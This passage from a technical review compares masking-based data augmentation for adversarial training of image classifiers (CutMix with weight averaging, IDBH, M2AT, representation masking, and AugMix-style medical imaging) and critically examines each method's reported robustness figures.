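With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. The network uses θ′ at test time. Averaging works a little like a vote among many snapshots of the network, which helps if the snapshots are about equally good but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting makes averaging less helpful because the later snapshots are worse. An augmentation that prevents this decline should therefore make averaging more useful, even if it does not improve any single snapshot.

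They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, trained for 400 epochs with the TRADES objective at a radius of 8/255. Every network used early stopping. They measured adversarial accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, plus one more attack. CutMix was better than cropping only when they averaged the parameters. Averaging raised adversarial accuracy from 53.7% to 54.4% with crops alone, and from about 52.5% (calculated from their result for a pair of networks) to 57.5% with CutMix.

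The snapshots' behavior fits this explanation. Three snapshots from one run without averaging all had an adversarial accuracy of about 53%, but on average each made 888 errors that the other two did not, out of 10,000 test images. With crops alone, the best τ was 0.9925, which averages over only about 130 steps, because a longer average included too many bad snapshots. With CutMix, a longer average was always better within the range tested.

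The next table compares crops and CutMix, both with averaging, in percent.

| Network and dataset | Clean, crops | Clean, CutMix | Attacked, crops | Attacked, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.12 | 80.57 | 50.52 | 52.28 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 84.32 | 86.09 | 54.44 | 57.50 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 86.02 | 87.25 | 57.17 | 60.07 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 59.05 | 62.97 | 28.75 | 30.50 |
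| WideResNet-28-10, SVHN | 92.87 | 94.52 | 56.83 | 57.32 |
| WideResNet-28-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 53.27 | 53.69 | 21.83 | 23.83 |

CutMix raised adversarial accuracy in every row. It also raised clean accuracy for the WideResNets but lowered it by 2.6 points for the ResNet-18, probably because the smaller network lacks the capacity to fit images that are both mixed and adversarially perturbed.

Cutout with averaging also beat crops with averaging, but it gained less from averaging than CutMix did because it did not prevent robust overfitting. Cutout and CutMix both worked best with patches 20 pixels wide, larger than the usual 16. Mixup improved adversarial accuracy by only 0.9 points, although it had done better than CutMix on common corruptions. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending two images destroys fine local detail that an adversarially trained network needs, while pasting a patch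 leaves the detail inside and outside the patch intact.

### Tuning the augmentation to the network

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, argue that augmentation can help without averaging if it is varied enough and neither too easy nor too hard. They measure hardness with a network *M* that has been adversarially trained without augmentation:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{adversarial accuracy of } M \text{ on the original test images}}{\text{adversarial accuracy of } M \text{ on the augmented test images}}$$

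For example, *M* scores 46.9% on the original images and about 30% when an 11-pixel Cutout square covers part of each, so the hardness is about 1.56. As hardness increased, robust overfitting shrank. Adversarial accuracy rose at first, usually with some loss of clean accuracy, but beyond a certain point both fell. More variety generally improved both. For instance, a Cutout square that moved around the image worked better than one that stayed in a single random position throughout training.

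Their own method, IDBH, flips the image, crops it, makes one change to its colour or shape, and then applies Random Erasing. The crop, called Cropshift, keeps part of the image and places it at a random position on a black background, so it deletes pixels, as Random Erasing does.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255 without weight averaging and tested with AutoAttack. All figures are averages of three runs. "Best" refers to the epoch with the highest accuracy under PGD.

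| Augmentation | Clean, best | Attacked, best | Clean, end | Attacked, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 82.50 | 48.21 | 83.99 | 42.46 |
| With Cutout | 83.35 | 49.18 | 84.14 | 47.75 |
| With CutMix | 82.47 | 49.73 | 81.51 | 48.09 |
| With AutoAugment and Cutout | 83.41 | 49.15 | 84.04 | 48.71 |
| IDBH, strong version | 83.96 | 50.74 | 84.92 | 49.99 |

IDBH scored higher at the end of training than flips and crops did at their best, on both measures. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from masking. Replacing Cropshift with an ordinary crop lowered the best adversarial accuracy by 0.6 points, but both versions used Random Erasing.

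The measured benefit of AutoAugment depends heavily on the attack used to test it. An earlier paper reported that AutoAugment greatly improved adversarial accuracy. Li and Spratling saw a similar improvement under PGD, but most of the advantage over an early-stopped baseline disappeared under AutoAttack.

These three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Augmentation reduces the late fall in adversarial accuracy, but early stopping also avoids much of that fall, so augmentation adds less when early stopping is used. In the table, Cutout adds 5.3 points at the end of training but only 1.0 at the best epoch. Rebuffi and colleagues' results without averaging agree with those of Rice and colleagues, and most of their gain appears only when averaging has a series of equally good snapshots to combine. Li and Spratling's gain comes from a more varied augmentation whose strength they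 tuned.

The effect of masking also depends on the network. Li and Spratling's best Cutout square was 20 pixels wide for PreActResNet-18 but only 8 for WideResNet-34-1, a much narrower network, so testing an augmentation with an unsuitable mask size could hide its benefit. On the narrower network, Cutout and CutMix did not improve the best adversarial accuracy by more than 0.1 points, and CutMix lowered clean accuracy by about four points.

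### Masking the perturbation

Instead of hiding part of the image, a program can hide part of the attack. Adachi, Hirakawa and colleagues (2023), in *Masking and Mixing Adversarial Training*, do this with a method they call M2AT:

1. Compute a perturbation δ for the whole image with ten-step PGD.
2. Draw a random rectangle, much as CutMix does.
3. Make one copy of the image with the perturbation only inside the rectangle and another with it only outside.
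4. Blend the two copies with a random weight λ between 0 and 1, and train on the result with a softened label.

If *M* is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside, the blended image is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \delta \odot \big(\lambda M + (1-\lambda)(1 - M)\big)$$

The whole photograph stays visible. With λ = 0.8, a colour change of 8 becomes 6.4 inside the rectangle and 1.6 outside, so the network trains on attacks whose strength varies across the image. The labels are very soft because the correct class gets an average weight of only one half.

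The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack directly optimizes for a wrong class to score higher than the correct one.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | 20-step CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.48 | 7.25 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 85.83 | 58.66 | 50.80 | 30.16 |
| PGD, masked perturbation only | 89.92 | 56.36 | 43.72 | – |
| M2AT | 93.16 | 83.35 | 80.66 | 56.90 |

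Masking the perturbation without the other steps raised clean accuracy by 4.1 points and lowered accuracy under PGD by 7.1 points, about what one would expect from training on a weaker attack.

The 80.66% for the full method is hard to believe. It is ten points above the best network in OODRobustBench, and accuracy drops by 24 points when the attack changes from PGD to CW. With the slightly smaller WideResNet-28-10, accuracy under PGD was only 63.06%. The soft labels may have caused PGD to miss errors that the network makes.

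Adachi and colleagues also attacked M2AT with perturbations computed on other networks, and accuracy stayed between 80.6% and 80.8%. Such perturbations are normally much less effective, yet for every network they tested, these worked almost exactly as well as perturbations made for the network itself, which suggests a mistake in the test. The CW results are also odd. Li and Spratling measured 53.4% under AutoAttack for a PGD-trained network of the same design, while Adachi and colleagues report 30.16% under CW. The CW attack may have used a different perturbation limit. Adachi and colleagues did not test M2AT with AutoAttack, so its true adversarial accuracy is unknown.

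### Masking the internal representation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking*, mask the signals inside the network. They first adversarially train a ResNet-18, then insert small extra blocks at three depths and continue adversarial training for 40 epochs. Each block uses a three-layer network *F* to split the incoming signals *f* into *F*(*f*), meant to carry what people would recognise in the picture, and the remainder. It sets random entries of each part to zero, at different rates, and adds the parts together again:

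$$\hat f = F(f) \odot M_1 + \big(f - F(f)\big) \odot M_2$$

On CIFAR-10, this lowered clean accuracy from 85.6% to 83.2%, but raised accuracy under PGD from 47.9% to 56.6% and under AutoAttack from 48.2% to 73.0%. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, so it is suspicious that accuracy is 16 points higher under it than under PGD. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to less aggressive settings for AutoAttack. Another likely reason is that their defence uses random masks, so an attack tuned to one set may fail simply because the next prediction uses another.

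They also tried an adaptive attack, which is better suited to this kind of defence. It reduced the accuracy of the network with the extra blocks from 50% to 26%, while the adversarially trained network without them hardly lost any accuracy. The blocks therefore appear to make the network considerably easier for an adaptive attacker to fool.

### Combined training under distribution shift

Protection against attacks also weakens when the test images change. Across the CIFAR-10 networks in OODRobustBench trained against L∞ attacks, adversarial accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on corrupted and naturally shifted images. It fell by 30 points on fog and 32 on low contrast, which also hurt adversarially trained networks when there is no attack. Some networks trained with AutoAugment also lost an unusually large amount of adversarial accuracy under noise. Augmentation chosen for accuracy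 under attack on ordinary images can therefore be a poor choice when the attacked images are also noisy.

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, tested a combination designed for both problems. It uses AugMix-style augmentation with changes in contrast, and no masking. For an image *x*, an augmented copy *a*(*x*) and an attacked copy *x* + δ, the loss is

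$$L\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{JSD}\big(h_\theta(x),\ h_\theta(a(x)),\ h_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term trains the network to classify the attacked copy correctly. JSD is the AugMix penalty that grows as the three outputs differ.

They trained five networks per method on each of three datasets: 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from lung ultrasound videos. The distribution shift was an artificial change in contrast. They measured accuracy and confidence together with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answers.

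| Images | Clean images | Changed contrast | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | no loss of accuracy | low Brier score, though augmentation alone did better | 3 to 5 points below plain adversarial training against stronger attacks |
| Mammograms | accuracy improved | second only to training on contrast changes alone | best of all methods up to a radius of 8 |
| Ultrasound | some loss of accuracy | worse than AugMix | below plain adversarial training, but above 70% at the largest radius |

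Plain adversarial training was sensitive to the contrast changes, so adding augmentation fixed a weakness. But the networks trained with augmentation were tested on the same kinds of contrast change used in their training. The experiment shows that one network can learn to handle an attack and a known shift together, but it gives little evidence about performance on images from a different hospital or scanner. It also doesn't show whether masking could replace the contrast changes in training.

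### Clean accuracy and cost

On CIFAR-10, none of the masking combinations with a credible adversarial accuracy recovers the clean accuracy of ordinary training. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches about 96%, compared with 86.1% for CutMix with averaging. Li and Spratling got closer with a WideResNet-34-10, where IDBH with averaging raised clean accuracy from 85.9% to 89.0%, roughly a third of the gap to ordinary training, and adversarial accuracy from 53.4% to 57.7%. M2AT comes within 2.3 points of ordinary training, but its adversarial accuracy is too doubtful to count. On the X-rays, plain adversarial training did not lower clean accuracy, so there was no gap to close.

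Training on extra images is a strong alternative. Li and Spratling cite a network of the same design that used half a million unlabelled images and reached 89.7% clean and 59.5% adversarial accuracy, both slightly higher than IDBH with averaging. They note that such methods process twice as many images per update.

Almost all the computation in these combinations goes to the attack. With ten-step PGD, training takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training with the same number of epochs. Masking adds almost no computation, and averaging requires only a second copy of the parameters. Tuning can take a lot of computation, however. Li and Spratling's reduced search space for IDBH contains 80 combinations of settings, and they did not have enough computing power for a full automatic search.

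With CutMix and averaging, a smaller network can match the accuracy of a larger one while using less compute. A WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million parameters trained this way reached 86.1% clean and 57.5% adversarial accuracy. A WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, trained with averaging but only crops, reached 86.0% and 57.2%.
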